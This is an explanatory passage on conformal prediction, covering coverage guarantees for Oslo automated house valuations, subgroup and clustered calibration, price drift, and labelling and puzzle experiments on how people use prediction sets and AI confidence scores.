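The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new homes, so the ranges from a particular set may contain fewer than 90% of future prices. Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to calculate this risk. With 19 calibration sales, there is about an 8% chance that the ranges will contain fewer than 80% of future prices. With about 8,800 sales, roughly the number in the Oslo calibration sets, the ranges will almost always contain between 89% and 91%.

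### What 90% means for one household

Even with a large calibration set, the guarantee is only marginal, which means it holds on average across all homes. If 80% of homes are ordinary and have 95% coverage, and 20% are unusual and have 70% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%, but an unusual home is six times as likely as an ordinary one to sell outside its range.

The overall figure does put some limit on how bad things can be for individuals. If more than half of homes had a failure rate above 20%, the overall failure rate would be above 10%. So at least half of homes must have coverage of 80% or more, where a home's coverage means the success rate for homes with the same recorded features. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, turns this reasoning into a general formula:

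share of homes with coverage of at least 1 − α/δ ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of homes have coverage of 50% or more. With δ = 0.1, the formula only guarantees that at least 90% of homes have coverage of zero or more, which is always true.

Developers can promise more if they estimate how much coverage varies between cases. In Colombo's tests of four conformal methods on four public datasets, with a target of 95%, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.01 would mean that at least 90% of cases had coverage of at least 65%, but an owner can't tell whether their flat is among that 90%.

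Ideally, the 90% coverage would hold for homes with any given set of features. Vovk, adapting a result by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee this for all possible patterns of prices and still give useful ranges. If a flat's exact size, age and coordinates match no earlier sale, other sales are informative about its price only under the assumption that similar flats have similar prices. Without that assumption, the flat could have any price and the past sales would look the same. A method that guarantees 90% coverage even then must give an infinitely wide range at least 90% of the time.

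The same problem affects prediction sets. To guarantee 90% coverage for every patient, the method must include each possible diagnosis in the set with a probability of at least 90%. With ten possible diagnoses, the set would contain at least nine on average.

The exception is when many cases have exactly the same recorded features. If a database records only the borough and number of bedrooms, a developer can calibrate a range on all the two-bedroom homes in one borough. The guarantee then holds for everyone with that record, but only because the record leaves out most of what makes a home different from its neighbours.

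Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could make a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. One way is to give every home a 99% range. Then only 1% of homes have prices outside their ranges, and even if all of those homes are in one group that makes up 10% of the total, that group still has 90% coverage. With normally distributed errors, 99% ranges are about 57% wider than 90% ranges. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution without assumptions about the data.

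Useful guarantees are possible again if someone chooses a limited set of groups in advance, such as city districts or age bands. But this brings back the reference class problem, because the homeowner's guarantee is for groups that somebody else chose.

### What happened in Oslo

*Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. The data include each flat's size, age, floor and location, but not its floor plan or interior quality. The researchers split the sales at random into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Their main model, which combines many small decision trees, gave an estimate within 10% of the sale price for 71% of flats and within 20% for about 94%.

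The sales data came from Eiendomsverdi, a Norwegian financial technology company that employed Hjort and funded his graduate studies. The researchers published their code, but the company doesn't make the data public, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

Hjort and colleagues compared four scores, which lead to different kinds of range when all calibration sales count equally.

| Score for each past sale | Resulting range for a new flat |
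|---|---|
| Error in kroner | The same width in kroner for every flat |
| Error divided by the valuation | The same percentage of the valuation for every flat |
| Error divided by its expected size, given the flat's size and the month of sale | Wider where the model expects larger errors |
| Distance of the price from the nearer end of a predicted range | Varies with all the features that the model uses |

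The last score is used in a method called conformalised quantile regression. For each flat, a model predicts a low price that only 5% of such flats should sell below and a high price that only 5% should sell above. These predictions can be wrong, so the method checks them against the calibration sales. If the ranges for those sales were NOK 100,000 too short at each end, a predicted range of NOK 3.5 million to NOK 4.6 million becomes NOK 3.4 million to NOK 4.7 million. If they were too wide, the method narrows the new range.

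The researchers combined each score with four ways of using the calibration sales. They counted all sales equally, used only sales from the same city district, used only sales within a kilometre, or gave nearby sales more weight. In the weighted version, a sale 800 metres away counted half as much as one next door, and one 1,600 metres away a sixteenth as much.

All 16 combinations came close to 90% coverage overall, as expected, because a random split makes the calibration and test flats exchangeable. The widths of the ranges differed more. Dividing the error by the valuation gave the narrowest ranges, with a median width of about 32% of the sale price however the researchers used the calibration sales. For a flat at the average price of NOK 4.28 million, that is roughly NOK 3.6 million to NOK 5.0 million, about the same as an FSD of 10% would give. Sellers may find such a range too wide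 to help them choose an asking price, even though half of the valuations were within NOK 240,000 of the sale price.

Hjort and colleagues measured how far coverage was from 90% in each area and averaged these gaps. The method that scored errors in kroner and counted all sales equally generally gave the largest average gap. One reason is that a range of NOK 700,000 either side is 14% of the price of a NOK 5 million flat but 23% of the price of a NOK 3 million flat. Average prices in the north-west and the east of the city differed by about as much as the prices of these two flats.

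Calibrating within each district worked best when the researchers compared districts. When they divided the map into a fine grid instead, ranges based on nearby sales did better, because errors also vary within districts. Conformalised quantile regression had small gaps even when all sales counted equally, and the researchers considered it the best general choice. Its advantage is that the model has already learned where prices are hard to predict.

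Owners can't tell from an average gap whether the ranges in their own district are too narrow or too wide. An average gap can also make coverage look more uneven than it is. In a grid square with ten test sales, chance alone would make observed coverage differ from 90% by about seven percentage points on average.

### Calibrating for smaller groups

Vovk shows that calibrating each group separately gives every group its own guarantee, because the rank argument also works within a group. The groups can't overlap, though, and each needs enough past cases.

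Norway's smaller municipalities don't have enough sales to calibrate their own price ranges. Hjort, Williams and Pensar (2024), in *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market*, studied 84,975 sales from 2015 in 286 municipalities. Oslo had 18,028 sales, but 167 municipalities had fewer than 100 each, and some had only ten. They used half the sales for calibration, which leaves a municipality with ten sales about five prediction errors, too few for a valid 90% range.

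They therefore pooled municipalities where the model's errors had a similar distribution, even if they were far apart. With a suitable number of pools, this brought coverage closer to 90% on average than either one national calibration or separate local ones. The smallest municipalities gained most, while coverage in the largest cities varied slightly more than with separate calibration. Pooling also weakens the guarantee, because coverage in a municipality can fall below 90% by as much as the error distributions within its pool differ. The number of pools is also hard to choose. Between 10 and 20 usually worked best, but an existing rule of thumb gave four.

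Separate calibration can fail badly in small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, a 2026 audit of models that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, found that coverage was too low in 44% of high-risk subgroups when one calibration was used for everyone, and in 71% when groups were calibrated separately. In one rare subgroup, separate calibration shrank the range to as little as a fifth of its usual width, and the range missed its coverage target.

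Results are better when groups are large. In simulations for *pintervals* (2026), a software package for prediction intervals, calibration methods that accounted for groups brought coverage in four large US regions closer to the target. Grouping can also make ranges narrower. In *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Automated Rental Valuations*, Van Besien (2026) calibrated 95% ranges for Flemish rents separately by number of bedrooms, which made them up to 5.3% narrower.

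A home usually belongs to several groups, such as old buildings, large flats and a particular district. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that guarantees coverage in every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. It sets each home's error limit by adding up adjustments for the groups the home belongs to. Being in an old building might add three percentage points, and being large might add two. The guarantee applies only to the groups on the list. If the list contains "old" and "large" but not "old and large", coverage for large old flats could still be too low.

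Small groups may get ranges that are wider than necessary. For a 90% target, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage in a listed group is at least 90% and at most

90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population).

With 8,787 calibration sales and 20 groups, a group with 5% of the homes has coverage between 90% and about 95%. For a group with 1% of the homes, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula doesn't rule out ranges that are far too wide. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group, but two identical flats can get different ranges by chance, which would be hard to explain to their owners.

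*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the features. One such group could be flats that sell for more than NOK 10 million. Their owners can't know in advance that their flats are in this group, but they would still benefit if the price ranges were reliable for such flats.

Developers may not know which groups matter, or may lack data on them. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested several existing methods on hospital records. Some improved coverage for sensitive groups, but often by giving much larger prediction sets. Calibrating on each patient's nearest neighbours gave results that changed with the random split of the data. The researchers' own method learns which past cases have similar error patterns and uses a weighted mixture of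 those patterns for each new case. In their tests, it made coverage more even without making sets much larger. It keeps the overall guarantee but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for any particular group.

These remedies mainly narrow the ranges for some homes and widen them for others. Giving the model better information can reduce the width much more. In *GeoConformal prediction* (2024), a study of Seattle house prices, adding each home's coordinates to the model reduced prediction uncertainty by 37% to 48%, depending on the area. However, most valuation models already use location.

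### When prices change

Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption in a housing market. Suppose errors are normally distributed and a range of 16% either side of the predicted price has 90% coverage. If all prices then rise by 10% and the model isn't updated, coverage falls to about 70%. The screen would still show "90%" and an equally narrow range.

The right correction depends on what has changed. If the mix of homes changes but each kind of home keeps the same price pattern, developers can give more weight to calibration homes that resemble the new mix. This could help a lender that calibrates on homes that sold but wants to value homes whose owners are refinancing. Weighting doesn't help if prices have risen for every kind of home. It also needs plenty of data. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that combining weighting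 with separate guarantees for subgroups gave unstable coverage when the subgroups were small.

When prices rise generally, developers can adjust old sales to today's price level before they train and calibrate the model. *Reliable region predictions for automated valuation models* (2017) did this with a large set of London sales and obtained reliable ranges. The adjustment relies on the price trend affecting homes systematically, so it could still fail in a district where prices moved differently.

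Hullman and colleagues describe online versions of conformal prediction, which adjust the error limit according to whether recent ranges contained the actual sale price. If too many prices fall outside, the next ranges become wider. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds a procedure that detects when the data have started to drift. These methods work best when outcomes arrive quickly, but house sales take months.

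More elaborate corrections may add little. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) combines three ways of weighting past cases with an online adjustment, and tests the method on 48 economic series, including inflation and energy data. When the researchers removed the components one by one, the weighting accounted for only a small part of the method's reliability.

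The Oslo experiment can't show how often its ranges would have contained the sale price after a change in the market, because its random split drew the training and test sales from the same two years. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this kind of drift thoroughly. Kmen, Navratil and Giannopoulos (2026), in *When Today’s Accuracy Fails Tomorrow*, criticise the widespread use of such splits in research on property prices, because the model is trained on the same market conditions in which it is tested. Using 44,498 sales of new flats in Vienna, they trained models on four years at a time and tested them only on later years. They studied valuations rather than ranges, but conformal prediction could be tested in the same way, by calibrating the ranges on one year's sales and counting how many of the next year's prices they contain.

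## Labelling experiments: do people decide better with prediction sets?

The Oslo study tested price ranges on past sales, without involving any sellers or buyers, so it can't show whether a 90% range helps anyone decide. Researchers have tested whether prediction sets help people decide, in experiments where people label photographs, sentences or sound recordings with a classifier's help. The sets usually made people more accurate, but the size of the gain depended on how many labels the sets contained.

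### What a participant sees

In one experiment, participants read Reddit comments and chose which of ten emotions each one expressed. One comment read "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you". The words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" appeared below it with three suggestions: admiration, approval and optimism. Participants could also choose any of the other seven emotions. They then saw the correct answer, optimism.

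Conformal prediction includes a label in the set if its score passes a threshold derived from past cases. The set may contain only one label if that label scores far higher than the others, and it is longer if several labels have similar scores. A short set therefore signals that the answer is probably clear, while a long set signals that the case needs more thought.

The 92% is marginal coverage, an average over all comments. It stays the same however long the set is, and long sets could contain the right answer less often than short ones. But the wording on the screen makes it easy to read the 92% as the probability that the set for the current comment contains the right answer.

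### Sets against a fixed list of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran this experiment as a preregistered randomised trial. They paid 450 people to do one of three tasks, with more pay for correct answers. In each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's three highest-ranked labels, and 50 saw conformal sets.

| Task | Labels to choose from | Stated coverage | Average size of conformal sets | Accuracy of the model alone | Advantage of conformal sets over the fixed list, in standard deviations |
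|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 94% | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 92% | 2.49 | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to | 20 | 98% | 1.82 | 91.1% | 0.7 |

The researchers measured how often the top three labels included the correct one, then calibrated the conformal sets to the same coverage. Both groups saw the same percentage on the screen. The conformal sets varied in length and were shorter on average than the fixed three-label lists.

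People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with conformal sets would outscore a randomly chosen one with fixed lists 61% to 69% of the time, depending on the task. In the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists, a gain of about two comments in 50. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster.

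In a follow-up, another 50 people did the emotion task with sets that had the same target coverage but averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Their accuracy was lower, at 56.9%. With groups of 50, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the main result. Fewer of the sets in the follow-up had a single label, and people did best with single-label sets.

Even with conformal sets, people did worse than the model alone in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, but the screen didn't show which label ranked first. Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better with that label than with a set.

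Participants chose a label from the conformal set at about the stated coverage rate, for example 92% of the time in the emotion task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of the sets may help people see when to trust one. But the similar rates don't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer. If they had rejected 8% of sets at random, they would have rejected a set containing the answer in about 7% of all cases and a set without it in fewer than 1%.

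### Easy, hard and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels and a search tool for finding them. Each of 599 participants labelled 16 images and earned $0.25 for each correct answer. One group saw no predictions, a second saw the model's top label, a third its top ten, and a fourth a conformal prediction set. The top-one and top-ten displays included the model's confidence scores, while the prediction sets listed labels in order of confidence without the scores.

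Four of the 16 images resembled those used to train and calibrate the model. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other 12, which made them out-of-distribution, or unlike that earlier data. Conformal prediction's guarantee does not apply to such images. In this experiment, the sets still contained the right label for at least 90% of the altered images, but they were much longer.

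The table gives estimated accuracy for four kinds of image.

| Images | Average set size | Top one | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy images, the model's top label was always right, so a set only added wrong alternatives. Sets helped most on hard images, but accuracy with sets on hard unaltered images fell from 74% to 53% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 51. People also overlooked correct labels in the sets. When people with sets mislabelled an unaltered image, the set contained the correct label about 60% of the time.

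For hard altered images, the top-ten list contained the right label only 60% of the time in the group with shorter sets and 20% in the group with longer ones. People were right more often with sets than with either kind of list, but sets weren't always worth showing. Where the sets averaged 91 labels, people who saw no predictions were right 52% of the time, about as often as people with sets and more often than people with either list.

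Across all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. These averages depend on which images the researchers chose, and they favoured difficult ones. Among 25,000 unaltered images, 56% had sets of at most one label, so sets and top labels would differ less in ordinary use. In every reported range of set sizes, between 94.6% and 97.8% of the sets for these images contained the correct label, against a target of 95%, so for this model, at least, the stated percentage was about right for both short and long sets.

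Participants couldn't tell which display helped them most. On average, they would pay $1.70 to keep the top label for another round, $1.84 to keep the top ten and $1.78 to keep sets. Each display had raised their earnings by only about $0.90 to $1.00, and sets had raised them most.

### Who benefits from a set

The averages can also hide differences between the people being labelled. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 participants for three new tasks. The tasks were to name a person's occupation from a photo, a person's occupation from a biography, and an actor's emotion from a recording. The researchers compared how much prediction sets improved accuracy for different groups of people being labelled.

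Ordinary conformal sets improved estimated accuracy for all eight groups, though the gain was statistically significant at the 5% level for only five. Calibrating each group separately to equalise coverage, which many specialists regard as the fair approach, made the gains less equal across groups in all three tasks.

| Task and groups | Largest coverage gap, in percentage points | Largest gap in average set size | Largest gain relative to smallest |
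|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

In each cell, the first figure is for one calibration and the second is for separate calibrations. The last column compares odds ratios (the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them), and a value of 1 in that column would mean that all groups gained equally. In the photo task with separate calibrations, the odds ratio was 1.37 for younger people and 0.91 for older people. If unaided participants were right 60% of the time for both groups, sets would raise that to 67% for the younger group and lower it to 58% for the older one. The fall for older people wasn't statistically significant, but gains were less equal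 with separate calibrations in every task.

The likely reason is set size. If the model is less accurate for one group, its sets miss the right label more often for that group. Equalising coverage means adding labels to that group's sets and removing them from the other group's, so the people who most needed help get the largest sets.

The effect of equalising coverage between groups depends on who reads the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme simulated users. An expert recognises the right label whenever the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. A guesser picks from the set at random, so the guesser's accuracy is the coverage divided by the set size. Suppose the easy group's sets have two labels and 95% coverage, while the hard group's have three labels and 85% coverage. Equalising coverage at 90% might leave the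 easy group with one label and the hard group with five. The expert's accuracy would then fall from 95% to 90% on the easy group and rise from 85% to 90% on the hard group. The guesser's would rise from 48% to 90% on the easy group and fall from 28% to 18% on the hard group.

Cresswell and colleagues found that unequal gains correlated with differences in set size between groups, but not with differences in coverage. They recommend equalising average set size instead of coverage. The correlation is based on only nine combinations of task and method, and one doesn't fit. In the biography task, a third method gave women and men sets of almost exactly the same average size, yet the gains were as unequal as with equalised coverage. Equalising size would also make sets miss the right label more often for the hard group. That could be a bad trade-off for patients whose specialist would recognise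 a rare disease if it were on the list.

### What a set leaves out

A long set is hard to use partly because it doesn't show how likely each label is. This is Hullman and colleagues' main objection to basing decisions on prediction sets. In their rash example, the set contains pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The same set could result from probabilities of 90%, 3% and 2%, or of 35%, 30% and 30%. If missing Lyme disease is nine times as bad as treating it needlessly, a doctor should treat it when its probability is above 10%. The doctor should therefore treat it in the second case but not in the first, and can't tell from the set which case applies.

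People who want the best average outcome, and know nothing beyond the calibrated probabilities they are given, do best by acting as if those probabilities were correct. There is no equivalent rule for prediction sets. A person might choose only among the labels in the set, guess between them, or use the set to check a first impression, and coverage doesn't determine which of these is best.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, reply that sets suit people who would rather be fairly sure of avoiding a bad outcome than do best on average. They prove that such people should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. With 95% coverage, the result will be at least as good as that worst outcome 95% of the time. The proof doesn't apply to people who care about averages, so it doesn't answer the objection for them.

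The rule also ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty for this:

score = worst harm inside the set + α × (worst harm outside − worst harm inside),

where α is the permitted share of misses and the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. The best action has the lowest score. Suppose a set with 95% coverage contains only pityriasis rosea and Lyme disease, and lymphoma is the one other possibility. The harms in the table are invented.

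| Action | Harm if pityriasis rosea | Harm if Lyme disease | Harm if lymphoma | Worst harm inside the set | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 500 | 60 | 82 |
| Antibiotics | 5 | 5 | 500 | 5 | 30 |
| Antibiotics and a biopsy | 15 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 17 |

Kiyani and colleagues' rule selects antibiotics alone, but adding the penalty makes the biopsy worthwhile, because a 5% chance of an undetected lymphoma outweighs the extra trouble. This calculation assumes that the 95% applies to patients like this one, which conformal prediction can't generally guarantee. Wang and Dobriban use the rule with marginal coverage anyway, and report fewer critical mistakes in tests on medical diagnosis and other tasks. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to choices where the action affects the outcome, by using a separate set for each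 action.

Developers can also choose the labels in a set with the decision in mind. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps the coverage guarantee but builds sets that reduce a penalty the user specifies. The penalty could then be small for a set of two diagnoses with the same treatment, and larger if the set also included a diagnosis that needs the opposite treatment. This answers the objection better than shorter sets alone, but somebody has to specify the penalties. A patient can discuss them with a doctor, whereas a loan applicant would be subject to the ones the bank chose.

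### Restricting people to the set

Another response is to limit which labels people can choose. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict system, in which people had to choose a label from the set, with a lenient one that added an "Other" option. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, sorting distorted photos into 16 categories. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict system led to higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive coverage level, which suggests that people who rejected the set were wrong too often for the extra option to improve accuracy.

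But under this restriction, someone who would have given the right answer unaided must give a wrong one if the set omits the right answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to limit how often this happens, under certain assumptions, and found a trade-off between limiting it and raising average accuracy. In medicine, the harm from restricting a doctor's choice would fall on the patient.

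A newer trial, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to a series of decisions. Its 1,600 participants played a game about containing a wildfire. Some could choose, at each step, only among actions whose AI scores were close to the best. They did about 30% better than players without this help, and over 2% better than the AI alone. These action sets have no coverage guarantee. The researchers found how far to narrow the choices by testing different limits on players, so the result supports narrowing people's options more than it supports conformal prediction.

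### Labelling for pay and deciding for oneself

Participants in the labelling trials lost the same small amount for every wrong answer, so accuracy was a sensible measure of success. Accuracy is a less suitable measure for patients, because mistaking lymphoma for a harmless rash does far more harm than the opposite mistake. Participants in both of Cresswell's trials also practised on 20 items and saw the correct answer after each response, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. A patient, however, may see only one set and wait months to find out whether it contained the right diagnosis.

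Participants also had to give an answer, so they couldn't wait, ask for a second opinion or supply missing facts, as a long set should encourage people to do when the decision matters. They also knew little about the strangers and objects they labelled, whereas a patient with a rash may remember a tick bite. The labelling trials covered only categories, so they don't show whether homeowners would make good use of a price range.

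The people in the photos and biographies are the closest these experiments come to affected persons, but they never saw a prediction set and no label had consequences for them. In real decisions, affected people might use a set differently from the person choosing the label. If a recruitment system returned five possible occupations for an applicant and the recruiter picked the wrong one, the other four would help the applicant argue for a review, provided the applicant was allowed to see them.

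## Puzzle and prediction experiments: do people use confidence scores well?

A confidence score supplies some of the information that a prediction set leaves out. In experiments, people are more likely to follow advice when its score is high. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how well the score matches how often the AI is right, and on whether people have information that the AI lacks.

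### Logic puzzles with helpful and misleading labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot test got only about 26% right, so its advice was worth considering.

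The researchers chose labels instead of percentages because earlier studies had classified the same percentage differently. In one, 75% counted as high confidence, and in another it counted as medium.

They also decided in advance which labels would be helpful. On eight puzzles, a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence. On seven, the labels were reversed. The other five had the moderate label. Participants didn't know how the labels had been assigned.

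Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on the eight puzzles with helpful labels. On the seven with misleading labels, it rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance. High confidence in a wrong answer persuaded some people to give up a right one, but low confidence in a right answer had a stronger effect. Among people who started with a wrong answer, Fregosi and colleagues found that the odds of rejecting right advice rather than accepting it were 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. Odds of 1 would mean that rejecting and accepting were equally common.

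Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "well-calibrated". On the eight puzzles with these labels, high confidence always meant a right answer and low confidence always meant a wrong one. This is perfect discrimination, which is stricter than calibration, and no real system achieves it on difficult questions. Each participant also saw misleading labels mixed in with the helpful ones, so the high and low labels matched the truth on only eight puzzles out of 15.

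The 20 points are therefore the gain when a label happens to be right. Across all 15 puzzles with high or low labels, the average gain was about 12 points. The helpful and misleading labels were also on different puzzles, so part of the difference in their effects may come from the puzzles themselves.

Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, at 2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale. Helpful labels scored only slightly better than misleading ones, at 2.21 versus 2.09. People seem to have judged the advice mostly by how confident it sounded.

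### Scores that are too high or too low

Real systems are more likely to be somewhat overconfident or underconfident across all their answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. People working alone named the right city 65% of the time. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants judged ten practice photos and then 30 more, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

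The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 126 people each time. In the second version, they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed the correct result after each practice photo and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the mismatch unaided | Noticed it when told | Accuracy gain unaided | Accuracy gain when told |
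|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

An average error of ten points in the confidence score removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Most people didn't notice the error, and telling them about it hardly improved their accuracy. The experiment had only 42 people in each group, so it can't rule out that telling them improved their accuracy by up to about four points when the AI was overconfident.

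With the warning, people using the overconfident AI adopted its advice 46% of the time instead of 70%. They accepted less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People also trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap for the AI in the experiment was 10. Someone who took 20 points off a score of 80% would have concluded that the AI was less accurate than people working alone and had good reason to ignore it. This can't explain the results for the underconfident AI, because the example for that group should have made people trust it more. Li and colleagues suggest that people who stop trusting an AI's confidence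 also stop trusting its answers. A warning that included the correct figure, such as "answers marked 80% are right 70% of the time", might work better than the word "overconfident".

### Why more trust doesn't always mean better decisions

Even a calibrated score may not help. In an early experiment, published in 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people tended to trust advice scored above 80% and doubt advice scored below 60%. This is a sensible way to use a score, but it didn't improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* explains that this was because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

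Suppose an AI advises Anna and Ben on 100 cases, and each of them is right 70% of the time without its help.

| AI's score | Cases | AI right | Anna right alone | Ben right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 42 | 50 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 70 | 70 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, and Anna and Ben use them in the same way. They follow the AI when the score is 90% and rely on their own judgement when it is 50%. Anna gets 54 + 28 = 82 cases right, more than she or the AI would alone. Ben gets 54 + 20 = 74, the same as if he had copied every AI answer. He can tell from a low score that an answer may be wrong, but his own judgement on those cases is no more accurate than the AI's.

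Agreement can also make people too confident. Suppose Ben starts with no preference between two answers, and the evidence makes him 80% sure of one. The AI uses the same evidence and gives the same answer with 80% confidence. Ben has learned nothing new, but if he treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, he multiplies his odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1, gets 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that treating overlapping information as independent can make people's decisions worse than they would be without the AI.

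Some overlap between people's errors and an AI's is normal. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where radiologists and AI find some of the same lesions difficult. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured the overlap on questions in areas such as bias and deceptive behaviour by AI. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 87% of the questions. The actual figure was 78% to 79%. That still left room for AI assistance to improve people's accuracy, but it changed their accuracy by only a few percentage points in either direction.

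A score is most useful when it discriminates well. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a formula for how much this matters. It assumes that a person has the same chance of being right on every case and switches to the AI's answer whenever that answer is more likely to be right:

combined accuracy = c[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit c − logit a)/d − d/2.

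Here c is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and logit x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The number d measures how far apart the AI's scores for right and wrong answers are, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for house valuations. The first term covers cases where people keep their own answer, and the second covers cases where they take the AI's.

Suppose a person is right 65% of the time. If they use an AI that is 75% accurate but whose confidence scores barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones (d = 0.3, an AUROC of 0.58), their combined accuracy is about 75%, no better than the AI alone. If they use an AI that is only 70% accurate but whose scores separate right from wrong answers well (d = 1.5, an AUROC of 0.86), combined accuracy rises to about 80%, because they can tell from the scores when to ignore the AI.

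Li and Steyvers then had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and name the most common colour. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But the formula applies to Anna, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the AI's score. The benefit would be smaller for Ben, who finds the same cases hard as the AI does.

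Developers can't judge a confidence score without knowing something about the people who will read it. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) builds on a proof that the best result people can get from an AI's confidence is limited by how well that confidence aligns with their own. The researchers tested this with a game in which people guess the colour of a card from a partly visible pile, and varied the alignment by choosing which cards to show.

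### Telling people where the uncertainty comes from

A confidence score could also come with a reason for the uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the aunt valuing a city home, tested whether distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty affects how people use house-price estimates. They called the two kinds "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty", explained them in a tutorial and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check.

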